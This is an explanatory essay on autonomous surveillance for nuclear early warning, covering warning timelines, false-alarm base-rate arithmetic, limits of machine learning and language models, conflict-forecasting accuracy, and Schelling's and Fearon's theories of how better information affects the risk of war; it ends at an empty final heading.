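# Autonomous surveillance and the risk of war: safety, control and predictability

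## What autonomous surveillance is and how it could affect war and peace

In autonomous surveillance, machines collect data, interpret it and raise alarms with little or no human work in between. Its main military use is early warning, which means detecting an attack, or preparations for one, soon enough to respond before it lands. Arctic radar stations already had automatic alarm bells in the 1950s, and the United States and the Soviet Union later automated parts of their missile warning. Machine learning, in which software derives rules from examples, has since widened the range of things a machine can look for, from the heat of a rocket motor to an odd pattern in troop movements.

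People disagree about whether autonomous surveillance makes war less likely. Supporters expect continuous monitoring by machines to make surprise attacks harder, reduce false alarms and give leaders more time. Critics fear it could expose the nuclear forces that deter attack by staying hidden, and they expect hurried decisions and machine errors that people act on. A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not happening. A missed attack is a real attack, or preparation for one, that the system doesn't report or that it reports but nobody believes.

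### From launch to decision

The American missile-warning system is the easiest to follow, because officials and outside specialists have described it in public for decades. If Russia fired intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the launch first, from the heat of the burning motors. Signal processing would separate that heat from the background, and classification would then match it to a type of event. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the system compared each heat signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground look similar in infrared, so the system has to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without swamping its operators with false detections. The senators called that balance a continuing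 problem.

The satellite data is then combined with data from other sources. Ground radars track the missile as a solid object, while the satellites detect only its heat. Under the rule of two-sensor confirmation (officially called "dual phenomenology"), a warning counts only if sensors working on different physical principles agree. The United States now has three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground radar for this purpose, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery*. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) describes additional satellites being developed for low orbits.

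People then assess the alarm. In 1980 the duty officers of four command posts conferred first. If the head of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) saw a possible threat, more senior officers joined, and if the threat persisted, so would the president. When Hart and Goldwater wrote, nobody had ever convened a conference of that last kind, with the president. People can draw on knowledge that no sensor provides. In 1983 a Soviet duty officer doubted a satellite warning partly because an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him, as Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues recount in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020).

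The decision to launch belongs to the president alone. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, estimated how the minutes would pass.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the exhaust and send data to the warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
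| 9–10 | The head of U.S. Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order, and the Pentagon checks the president's identity and transmits it |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

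On this timetable, the president hears of the attack before radar has confirmed it. Faster software could save at most the three minutes between detection and the first confidence report. It would not let radar detect the missiles any sooner, and it would do little to shorten the five minutes that officers may need to get the president and advisers on a call.

### Why minutes matter

Missiles from Russian territory take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines close to the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have less time. The Congressional Research Service reports that the American president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, cite a maximum of 12, and Blair's timetable leaves about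 seven. Land-based missiles can leave two minutes after their crews receive the order, and the launch cannot then be reversed.

The time pressure comes from launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons on evidence of an incoming attack, before it lands. Russia and the United States keep forces ready to do this, but France does not. Critics argue that the pressure could start a nuclear war by mistake. Defenders answer that a US president is free to wait, and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack.

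A president's freedom to wait after a warning of attack depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A leader who trusts that the submarines will survive can wait to see whether the warning is real, while one who expects to lose most of the arsenal within half an hour has a reason to fire before checking. The same worry affects crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first. In 2010, the Obama administration rejected one possible remedy, taking missiles off alert. According to Brown and Lewis, it reasoned that an adversary might attack in a crisis before the missiles were back on alert.

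### What fixed rules have done since the 1950s

In the early 1950s, engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built an automatic alarm for the Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, a chain of radars built across Arctic Alaska and Canada to detect Soviet bombers. *Distant Early Warning Line Radars* (Naka and Ward, 2000) gives two reasons for the alarm. An ordinary radar station needed several hundred people, and planners wanted about ten at each Arctic site. People are also unreliable at noticing very rare events, especially when they have other work to do. The alarm was a meter with two needles. One needle moved with the strength of the radar signal, and a bell rang when it touched the other, which marked a threshold.

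A lower threshold would have caught more bombers on each sweep but also caused more false alarms. Each radar made 1,728,000 yes-or-no decisions a day (100 directions × six distance bands × two antenna turns a minute × 1,440 minutes). The designers wanted one false alarm a day, so the chance of a false alarm on any single decision had to be about 6 in 10 million. They accepted a 90% chance of detecting a bomber on one sweep because the aircraft would stay in view for several. If the misses are independent, two sweeps detect 99% of bombers.

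The alarms worked less well in practice than the calculations had suggested, as Naka, who had led the work on them, conceded. Birds and bush pilots set off many false alarms on the radars that covered the low-altitude gaps between stations, and these radars lasted only a few years. Stations turned off the automatic alarms on the main search radars, probably because operators had trouble tuning the equipment.

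Computers soon took over combining data from different sources. SAGE, an American air-defence network, opened its first centre in July 1958. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's history of the system, computers merged radar detections sent over telephone lines into aircraft tracks and guided fighters towards the targets, though each centre still had over 100 operator stations. Computers later classified missiles at the warning radar in Thule, Greenland. The online history *BMEWS* describes how two IBM computers there calculated whether an object could threaten North America and sent a probable impact area to a map display at NORAD.

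Systems following fixed rules have run every stage up to the alarm for more than half a century. People still assessed the alarms and decided what to do, which Boulanin and colleagues attribute to the poor sensors and frequent false alarms of the period. These made both superpowers reluctant to automate more.

### What machine learning and language models add

An engineer set the DEW Line's alarm threshold and could explain why the alarm had sounded. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, adjusts a very large number of internal values until its outputs fit the examples in its training data, and nobody can simply read its rule from those values. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) sees the main danger as a wrong call by the network that its operators have neither the time nor the information to challenge. Messmer also sees a benefit, since a system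 that recognises patterns faster than people do could leave leaders more time to decide.

Autonomy could improve surveillance at several stages. At the sensor, a drone or underwater vehicle could process its own data and recognise a situation, such as an unusual movement of troops, rather than only react to a signal as a fixed rule would. In signal processing and classification, learned filters can remove more noise. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* describes one such project, for satellites that produce some 1,200 false alarms for each real launch. When analysts combine sources, machine learning can find correlations across large, varied collections of intelligence. Boulanin and colleagues add that it could help with prediction, including estimating whether a rival is preparing a nuclear attack.

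Language models work with ordinary text, so an officer can ask a question in plain words and receive a summary or a recommendation. Older displays showed tracks and numbers that officers had to interpret themselves, but a written summary already contains an interpretation, so the model does part of the assessment. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, warn that layout and phrasing can push a decision-maker towards escalation even when the system recommends nothing, and that easy conversation may lead operators to overrate the system's abilities. Both effects would increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

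### Warning, prediction and tracking

Autonomous surveillance includes warning of an attack under way, predicting an attack before it starts and tracking the other side's forces. These activities use some of the same satellites and software but carry different risks, so arguments that treat them as one activity often go wrong.

Warning of an attack under way is mostly a problem of physics. A rocket motor gives off heat, and a ballistic missile follows a path that a computer can calculate. Tests and space launches supply real examples to learn from. There are only minutes to act, and the chief worry is that leaders will believe a false alarm.

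Predicting an attack depends on judging intentions. Troops on exercise can look much like troops about to invade, and their country's leader may not have decided yet whether to invade. Chernavskikh and Palayer contrast calculating where a missile will land, which machines do well, with inferring a government's resolve from its actions. More capable models will only partly close that gap because there is little evidence to learn from. Few nuclear crises have occurred, as Messmer points out, and each depended on the history and strategic habits of the states involved. A correct prediction could give diplomats days to respond, but a false warning could persuade a government to strike a rival that had no plan to attack.

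Tracking of targets such as mobile missile launchers and submarines continues in both peacetime and crises. Accurate tracking is itself dangerous, because a state that can find all of another's hidden weapons may be able to destroy them. The second state then loses its second-strike capability, even if the first never meant to use the information. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, but smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, to be more exposed. Yet similar capabilities may help states verify arms-control treaties.

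A false alarm that leads to a launch is a case of accidental escalation, in which a conflict grows because of an error, malfunction or unauthorised act. Tracking is more likely to cause inadvertent escalation, in which one side's deliberate act affects the other in a way it did not intend. A navy might follow enemy submarines to protect its convoys and convince the enemy that a strike on its nuclear deterrent was coming. Entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear forces or sensors, makes inadvertent escalation more likely. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, so an enemy that disabled them to win a conventional battle would also blind the United States to a nuclear strike.

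### Safer, controllable, predictable

"Safer" means that war is less likely or less destructive. A system could improve one of these and worsen the other. For example, a system that halved the yearly chance of war but made any war three times as destructive would raise the expected destruction by half.

"Controllable" means that leaders can understand, stop and reverse what is happening. One can test a given system by asking whether its operators can tell which data triggered an alarm and whether they can cancel the response. Leaders can recall bombers that take off on a warning, but not missiles.

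A relationship between states is predictable when each side can foresee how the other will react. A reliable machine does not guarantee this. Software that gives the same output every time helps a rival foresee events only if the rival knows the software's rules and what people will do with the output.

A system can improve safety while weakening control and predictability. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed Perimetr, a semi-automatic system for nuclear retaliation. Once switched on, it would pass the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker if a nuclear weapon hit Soviet soil and the link to the General Staff was lost. Boulanin and colleagues report that one purpose was to keep an overeager leader from firing too early in a crisis, since retaliation was certain even if the leader waited. That made war by mistake less likely. But the system also left the final decision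 to a few officers whom no surviving leader could contact to stop a launch. And because Moscow kept Perimetr secret until the end of the Cold War, Washington could not account for it when predicting Soviet actions.

### The limits of the evidence

No nuclear attack has tested a modern warning system. Operating records can therefore show how often such systems raise false alarms, but they provide almost no evidence of how often the systems would miss a real attack or how leaders would respond to a true warning. Air defences have faced real attacks, but the targets were different and far less was at stake. Statistics on past wars cover many cases, but few involve nuclear weapons, and states that invest in surveillance also differ from others in many other ways. Players in a crisis game know that nobody will die. Theorists can analyse situations that have never occurred, but they have to make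 assumptions about how leaders think.

The DEW Line's designers had the same difficulty. They checked their calculations by flying a B-29 bomber past radars in Illinois, on courses they had chosen, with the radar crews expecting it. Soviet bombers never came, so nobody learned whether the few people at the Arctic stations would have believed a real alarm after years of false ones.

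## How likely an alarm of a rare attack is to be true

A crew that has heard only false alarms for years may be right to doubt the next one, even if its equipment is excellent. The chance that an alarm is true depends on the share of attacks the sensor detects, the share of harmless events it mistakes for attacks, and the base rate, which is the share of all events it examines that are attacks. Surprise attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very accurate sensor can be false.

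### Moving the threshold

The DEW Line's designers had to trade missed bombers against false alarms. Any detector that scores events and sounds an alarm above a threshold involves the same trade-off. Some harmless events score higher than some attacks, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, describe this trade-off in software that forecasts outbreaks of armed conflict. With a high threshold, the software's few warnings are usually correct, but it misses many outbreaks.

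Reducing missed attacks and false alarms at the same time requires a better detector. A common measure of a detector's quality is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless event. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC does not depend on how rare attacks are, so a detector can have an excellent AUC and still raise mostly false alarms.

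### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose one examined event in 100,000 is an attack, and a sensor flags 99% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless events. Among 10 million events there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would flag 99 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless events, so only about 1% of its flags would be true.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a single flag:

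odds of an attack after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the sensor flags an attack divided by the probability that it flags a harmless event, here 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990. Multiplying the odds of an attack before the flag, 1 to 99,999, by this ratio gives odds after the flag of 990 to 99,999, or about 1 to 101. The flag is therefore still probably false, even though it raises the probability of an attack almost a thousandfold.

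Changing one thing at a time gives very different results.

| Change to the example | Odds of an attack after the flag | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 990 to 99,999 | about 1% |
| The sensor raises a tenth as many false flags | 9,900 to 99,999 | about 9% |
| A second, independent sensor of the original quality agrees | 980,100 to 99,999 | about 91% |
| A second report repeats the first sensor's data | 990 to 99,999 | about 1% |
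| One event in 1,000 is an attack | 990 to 999 | about 50% |

Even a tenfold cut in false flags would leave ten false flags for every true one. Similarly, in the Northrop project that Reim described, an 80% cut would still leave 240 false alarms for each real launch.

The absence of an alarm is much more informative. If the sensor flags nothing, the chance that a given event is an attack falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10 million. This estimate assumes that the sensor detects 99% of attacks, a rate nobody can measure without real attacks.

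### Why the second sensor has to be different

Two-sensor confirmation works because the likelihood ratios of independent sensors multiply. In the example, the second sensor is no better than the first, but agreement between them raises the probability of a real attack far more than the tenfold improvement in one sensor does. Whatever fools one sensor must not also tend to fool the other. Sunlight reflected from high clouds can look like a rocket motor in infrared, but it doesn't return a radar echo like a missile's. Perimetr, the Soviet retaliation system, used the same principle to detect nuclear explosions. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that it combined radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. An earthquake would shake the ground without raising the radiation level.

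Two command posts that display data from the same satellite will always agree, so their agreement adds no evidence of an attack. Many real cases fall between this and two fully independent sensors. Suppose that when the first sensor gives a false alarm, the second also gives one a tenth of the time, because the same conditions cause errors in both. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is then only about 9%, compared with 91% if their errors were independent.

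If each sensor catches 99% of attacks, both catch 98%, so requiring them to agree roughly doubles the share of missed attacks. Waiting for the second sensor could also use up five of the seven minutes the president has to deliberate on Blair's timetable.

### When war seems near

An attack is more likely in a crisis, so a leader would be wrong to take every alarm as calmly then as in peacetime. In the example, raising the base rate to 1 in 1,000 makes a single flag true about half the time. Context can also make an alarm less likely to be true. In 1983, the small number of missiles reported to the Soviet duty officer lowered the odds that the attack was real.

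Nobody can measure the base rate of nuclear attack, so a leader has to judge it, and one who wrongly believes that war is near will find every alarm more convincing. If the true rate is still 1 in 100,000, this leader may give each alarm an even chance of being true when about 99 in 100 are false. A recurring fault can also make an attack seem more likely than it is. Starting from the true rate, one alarm raises the apparent chance of an attack to 1%. If the same fault produces a second alarm and the leader treats it as independent evidence, the apparent chance rises to 91%.

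Crises also produce more unusual but harmless activity, because both sides put forces on alert and move them. If that made false alarms ten times as common, an alarm at the crisis base rate would be true about 9% of the time instead of 50%. A detector tuned in peacetime could therefore become less reliable just as leaders became more willing to believe it.

An alarm that is probably false can still justify some action. Mueller and Rauh calculated when a forecast of armed conflict should trigger an attempt at prevention. They assumed that an attempt costs $1 billion and a conflict costs $100 billion. If a quarter of attempts succeed, acting pays once the chance of conflict exceeds 4% (1 ÷ (0.25 × 100)). If only 5% succeed, the threshold is 20%. The best thresholds in their data were close to these values, at 4.7% and about 20%. At the lower threshold, only 16% of the warnings came before an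 outbreak, but acting on them still saved money under these assumptions.

The same reasoning supports responding to a doubtful missile warning with steps that do little harm if the warning is false, such as checking the sensors or telephoning the other government. It does not support a launch, because launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. Sending up bombers falls in between, because it could set off alarms on the other side.

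### What AI can improve

Machine learning can raise the likelihood ratio by filtering out more noise and combining weak signs. Three independent signs that are each ten times as common before an attack as at other times have a joint likelihood ratio of 1,000. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, forecasts that AI will monitor more activity in finer detail, including new construction at nuclear sites and unusual movements of vehicles or key personnel.

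AI could also monitor the warning network. Software that looks for anomalies and errors could help a crew recognise a failing sensor before its data cause an alarm, and could bring in substitute satellites if some were lost. But it could also mistake a technical fault for an attack. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of a headquarters that loses contact with several early-warning sensors. If an AI wrongly flagged this as an attack, it might lead a government to escalate. Their study draws on earlier literature and two expert workshops, so it identifies ways AI could help or fail without estimating how often either would happen.

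### What limits the improvement

The most basic limit is that there have been so few crises and wars to learn from that most of the available training data come from peacetime, as McDonnell and colleagues point out. The same act can mean different things in peacetime and in war. A program trained on peacetime data might treat a massive cyberattack as grounds for nuclear retaliation. But in a war that had already killed thousands, choosing a cyberattack over a missile strike might be a step towards de-escalation.

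Engineers can simulate the missing attacks, but the program then learns what its designers think an attack looks like. Testing has the same weakness. If a program detects all 300 attacks in a simulated test, its designers can be 95% confident that it would miss no more than about 1% of similar attacks, but they cannot conclude the same about an attack nobody thought to simulate.

Machine learning can stay accurate in unfamiliar conditions. Mueller, Rauh and Seimon (2024), in *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*, found that their forecasts of armed conflict, which rely partly on newspaper articles, stayed about as accurate during the COVID-19 pandemic, when news coverage changed sharply. But their method retrains the model each month on the latest outbreaks of conflict, and a detector of nuclear attack would have no such outcomes to learn from.

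Confidence scores can also mislead. A program is well calibrated if events to which it assigns a 90% chance of being attacks turn out to be attacks 90% of the time. Because real attacks are so scarce, designers might train a program on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events. Unless someone corrected for this, its scores would be calibrated for a world in which half of all events are attacks. With the sensor from the worked example, it would report 99.9% confidence that a flagged event was an attack, when only about 1% of flagged events are. Verbal estimates can be misread too. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a leader asking an AI whether an attack is "likely". The AI applies the word to any chance above 50%, but the leader takes the answer to mean something much closer to certainty.

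An opponent can exploit all of these weaknesses. The error rates in the example are for harmless events that fool the sensor by chance, but an opponent can arrange events to look harmless or threatening, and will do so where the sensor is weakest. McDonnell and colleagues also warn that an opponent could provoke a decision to escalate by tampering with a warning system's training data. High accuracy in routine use is therefore weak evidence that a system will be accurate when an opponent is trying to deceive it.

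AI can also undo the independence that two-sensor confirmation relies on. Programs trained on the same simulated attacks may misread satellite and radar data in the same way. Errors can also pass from one program to another. In one scenario from McDonnell and colleagues, an AI gives too much weight to a routine change in the movements of a rival's nuclear forces, and a second AI includes that finding in its summary for national leaders. An official who receives both outputs may mistake them for two independent warnings.

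### How well forecasters predict wars

Forecasters of armed conflict have an easier version of this problem, because conflicts break out often enough for them to count their errors. One of the leading systems is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. Every month it predicts the number of deaths in conflicts that involve at least one government, one to 36 months ahead, according to PRIO's *VIEWS*. Its machine-learning models use data on past violence, economic and social conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. The predictions cover whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, squares about 55 km across.

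PRIO reports that VIEWS correctly named six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. These scores are hard to judge because large wars tend to continue, and PRIO does not compare the scores with the result of repeating the previous year's list. Conflict in general is also not rare. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts 77 countries, 40% of the total, with at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025.

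Predicting exactly where people will die is harder. In early 2023 VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares along the border between Kenya and Somalia, but only seven squares had that many. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) notes that the forecast closely resembled the previous year's violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) shows that a model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. A model based only on past violence reached an AUC of 0.93 over a 36-month period, but its average precision, a measure of how many warnings prove correct across different thresholds, was 0.27. The best version of VIEWS in the comparison did only slightly better.

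Outbreaks of violence in previously peaceful places are the hardest to predict. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier contest to forecast changes in the number of deaths. Most models did worse than a forecast of no change, and even the sophisticated ones tended to miss these outbreaks. Because 87% of the monthly country records contain no deaths, a single best estimate is usually close to zero.

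For the next contest, the organisers therefore asked 13 teams to estimate the probability of each possible death toll. The organisers give the example of a place with a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120. The average is 1.2 deaths, which looks minor even though there is a small risk of a massacre.

Mueller and Rauh measured how much harder new conflicts are to predict than renewed ones, using a separate system based on news articles and records of past violence. They counted any month with at least one death as conflict. The monthly risk of renewed conflict was close to 40% just after fighting stopped, 0.5% after two years and about 0.2% after ten. Across all cases the system had an AUC of 0.92, and three facts about past violence were enough to reach that score. In countries that had been at peace for ten years, those facts were almost useless, with an AUC of 0.53. Adding the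 news articles raised it to 0.79.

A later version forecasts armed conflict over the next 12 months and uses a higher threshold for what counts as conflict. It can predict half of all outbreaks with more than 80% of its warnings correct. For outbreaks after more than five years of peace, Mueller and colleagues report that about 20% of warnings are correct when the system predicts 20% of outbreaks. At that rate, for every 100 such outbreaks, it would predict 20, miss 80 and raise about 80 false alarms.

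Some of those false alarms would be reasonable. The earlier system showed a high risk in Lesotho in 2014, when soldiers fired shots in an apparent coup attempt but no conflict deaths followed. A warning that helped prevent violence would also count as a false alarm, so forecasts are harder to score when governments act on them. The earlier system also missed some violence, giving no warning of what happened in Belarus in 2020.

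Even these results provide little evidence about surprise attacks by one state on another. Mueller and colleagues state that their system predicts political violence within countries, not invasions. VIEWS does cover wars between states, but its list of the ten countries likely to have the most battle deaths in 2026, based on data to October 2025, did not include Iran. The United States and Iran went to war in February 2026 and fought for five weeks, according to ACAPS's *Four scenarios for the US Israel Iran regional conflict* (2026). A government that relied on the list to warn it of new wars would have had no warning of this one, though the war doesn't by itself prove the list wrong, since a country's place depends on the whole year's death toll.

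## Theories of how better surveillance prevents war

A warning system could prevent a war even if it never detects an attack. If both sides expect their preparations to be noticed, each is less tempted to launch a surprise attack and has less reason to fear one. Better surveillance might also correct a government's mistaken beliefs about a rival, or give leaders more time to think.

### The fear of surprise attack

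In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two governments that both prefer peace could go to war out of fear alone. A later version, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may think the other is about to shoot in self-defence, which makes shooting first look like the safe choice.

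A simplified version of Schelling's model shows what warning can change. Let p be the chance of being attacked, as a government sees it. Let L be its loss if an attack surprises it, and F its loss if it strikes first. The government strikes first if

p × L > F

With invented figures of L = 100 and F = 60, it strikes when p is above 0.60. If better warning let it get its bombers off the ground before the first explosions, cutting L to 70, the threshold would rise to about 0.86 (60 ÷ 70). If L fell below 60, even the certainty of an attack would not justify striking first.

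In this example, better warning changes a government's decision only if the government puts the chance of attack between 60% and 86%. A government with a lower estimate would have waited anyway, and one with a higher estimate would still strike.

The model assumes that the government cares only about average losses, so it has no moral objection to starting a war. It also assumes that the government must either strike or wait, that it cannot contact its rival, and that its own preparations do not affect p. The model keeps F fixed, though sensors that locate the rival's missiles could lower it.

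Schelling's own model takes account of the peace that a needless first strike would destroy. It values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at h, being surprised at −h, and a simultaneous attack by both sides at 0. Waiting is better as long as the chance of being attacked is below 1 − h. If h is 0.5, a government waits until that chance reaches 50%.

### When fear feeds on itself

Schelling wanted to know whether each side's fear would increase the other's. He found that between two rational governments that know the basic risk each poses, fear either adds nothing to that risk or makes war certain. Suppose h is 0.5 and each side has a 20% chance of attacking by accident or out of irrationality. Both can see that 20% is too low to justify a first strike, so neither has to worry that the other will attack out of fear. If one side's chance is 80%, the other will strike in self-defence, and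 the first side, knowing this, will strike too.

Fear can build up gradually if nervousness makes each side more likely to attack. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 5% plus a fixed fraction of the chance it assigns to an attack by the other. If the fraction is 0.5, both chances settle at 10%. They settle at 25% if it is 0.8, and reach 100% if it is 0.95. Surveillance that showed each side the other's bombers still on the ground could keep the fraction low.

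Schelling argued that an imperfect warning system can produce the same spiral between calm, rational governments. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will demand less evidence before it responds. That makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm, which gives its rival a reason to demand less evidence too. Both end up in more danger than if they had kept their systems less sensitive. In the symmetrical version of his model, the two sides do best by agreeing to have no warning systems, provided that they value peace more than a surprise attack.

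Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can look at a radar but cannot see how long officers will wait for confirmation in a crisis. A threshold in software would be no easier to check, because its owner could change it after the inspectors left.

AI may not reduce false alarms, because a frightened government may use the whole improvement in its detectors to miss fewer attacks instead. Schelling noted that some improvements in warning could even increase false alarms. He suggested that the richer side might pay to improve its rival's system, because each side suffers from the other's errors.

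Surveillance can also help an innocent government prove that it isn't attacking. Schelling quotes a scenario from the Soviet minister Andrei Gromyko, in which meteors or interference on a radar screen cause Soviet bombers to take off. American bombers respond, the two fleets notice each other over the Arctic, and each side concludes that a real attack has begun. To stop the escalation, both governments would need a way to turn back together and check within hours that the other side's aircraft were turning back too. A radar network that could not reliably catch a bomber trying to hide might still work for this, because both sides would want their aircraft to be seen.

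### Misjudged strength and resolve

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that fear of surprise attack often starts a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, they did not worry about it until late in the crisis. They had also lived at peace with the same weapons before the crisis. Fearon thinks it more plausible that the advantage of striking first makes other disputes harder to settle.

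Fearon argues that because war is costly, there should usually be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each state (half of $100, minus $20), so both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30.

Overconfidence can rule out every such deal. If both states are sure of winning, each expects $80 from war and will accept no less. Even if each puts its chances at 75%, each will demand at least $55, and together these demands exceed the $100 they are dividing. Surveillance that gave the two states the same accurate picture of their forces would make a peaceful split possible again.

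Early warning can help prevent war even when both states judge their chances correctly. Suppose two states are dividing $100, war would cost each of them $20, and whoever attacks first wins everything 60% of the time. Each state can then expect $40 from attacking first, so a split will last only if it gives both at least $40. If the first attacker wins 75% of the time, each can expect $55, and no split of $100 can give both that much. Early warning that takes away the advantage of surprise would bring the odds closer to even and leave more room for a deal.

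Surveillance reveals more about a government's military strength, such as how many tanks it has, than about its willingness to fight. Expensive actions such as mobilising troops provide some evidence of that willingness, because a government that was bluffing would be less likely to take them. But Fearon points out that a government may have to run a real risk of war to convince its rival that it is willing to fight.

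Statements alone often fail to convince other states. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely discounted such statements because they knew Russia had a reason to exaggerate. On 18 July the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor also concealed how far he supported Austria's plans, and he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, partly because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor.

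Governments also keep secrets that would lose their military value if revealed. In 1904 Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan knew how far its own army had improved, and its much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region had increased the two sides' disagreement about who would win. Japan could not simply announce what it knew, since the Russians would have had no reason to believe it and explaining its plan of attack might have ruined the plan. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan went to war.

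Surveillance can prevent a war in the way Fearon's argument suggests only if both sides see the evidence and trust it. AI could make that trust harder to establish. A government can examine a photograph of its rival's missiles, but to accept an AI's estimate of the rival's readiness, it also has to trust the software.

Some wars would remain possible even with perfect information. A state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it won't demand more later, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now, even if both agree on who would win. The rival could learn from accurate monitoring how little time it has left to act. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to a race to build superintelligent AI and describes this commitment problem as more dangerous than hidden information.

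Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance helps determine which disputes end in war. If so, a single crisis that ended peacefully is weak evidence of whether surveillance helped. Comparisons of many cases, such as Early and Gartzke's study of reconnaissance satellites, are a better test.

### Whether faster machines give leaders more time

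Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear arms control, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI will be hugely beneficial for warning and detection, but that the president must keep the decision to launch. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A human can remain in the loop and still have very little time to decide. McDonnell and colleagues list more time for decisions among the possible benefits of AI and less among its risks.

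In a missile attack, faster software could give the president only a little more time to deliberate. On Blair's timetable, it could save three minutes, which would give the president about ten minutes instead of seven, but only if officials passed on all the time they saved. A missile from a submarine near the coast could land after 15 minutes. The president's briefing would end after ten, and ordering and carrying out a launch in response would take at least another five. The president would then have no time to deliberate without the faster software, and at most three minutes with it.

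Faster weapons have cancelled out the benefits of surveillance before. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would photograph each other's military forces from the air. Schelling soon considered photographs of troop and aircraft movements an obsolete way to look for an attack. Hydrogen bombs had reduced the number of aircraft an attacker needed, missiles were about to shorten the time between preparation and impact, and missile submarines would be hard to watch. An inspection system would have to report suspicious activity within a few hours at most, and eventually within minutes, without too many false alarms, and Schelling saw no assurance that anyone could build one.

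Military plans can also use up the time that faster analysis saves. Commanders may ask for an earlier decision so that more of their missiles escape destruction. The president gets more time to deliberate only if the launch procedure reserves the saved minutes for that.

AI may be more useful before any missile is launched. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, suggests that the best case for it is in peacetime or a period of heightened warning. If AI detected preparations several days before an attack, a government could take precautions that it cannot keep up permanently. Schelling's examples include putting more bombers in the air, keeping crews on duty around the clock and grounding civilian aircraft to make enemy bombers easier to recognise.

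Those steps could deter an attack for a while, but the enemy might wait until the crews were tired and the bombers had to land. That prospect would tempt the government to strike before its defences weakened. Schelling proposed using the extra days to negotiate limits on both sides' forces. The government would need to decide in advance what to ask for and how each side could check that the other was complying.

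Forces that can survive an attack may provide more time than faster warning does. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted forces that "do not have to go off like a match" when the warning lights start flashing. In the p × L model, such forces reduce L whether or not the warning arrives in time, while warning reduces L only if someone believes it and acts before the attack lands.

### Watching everyone

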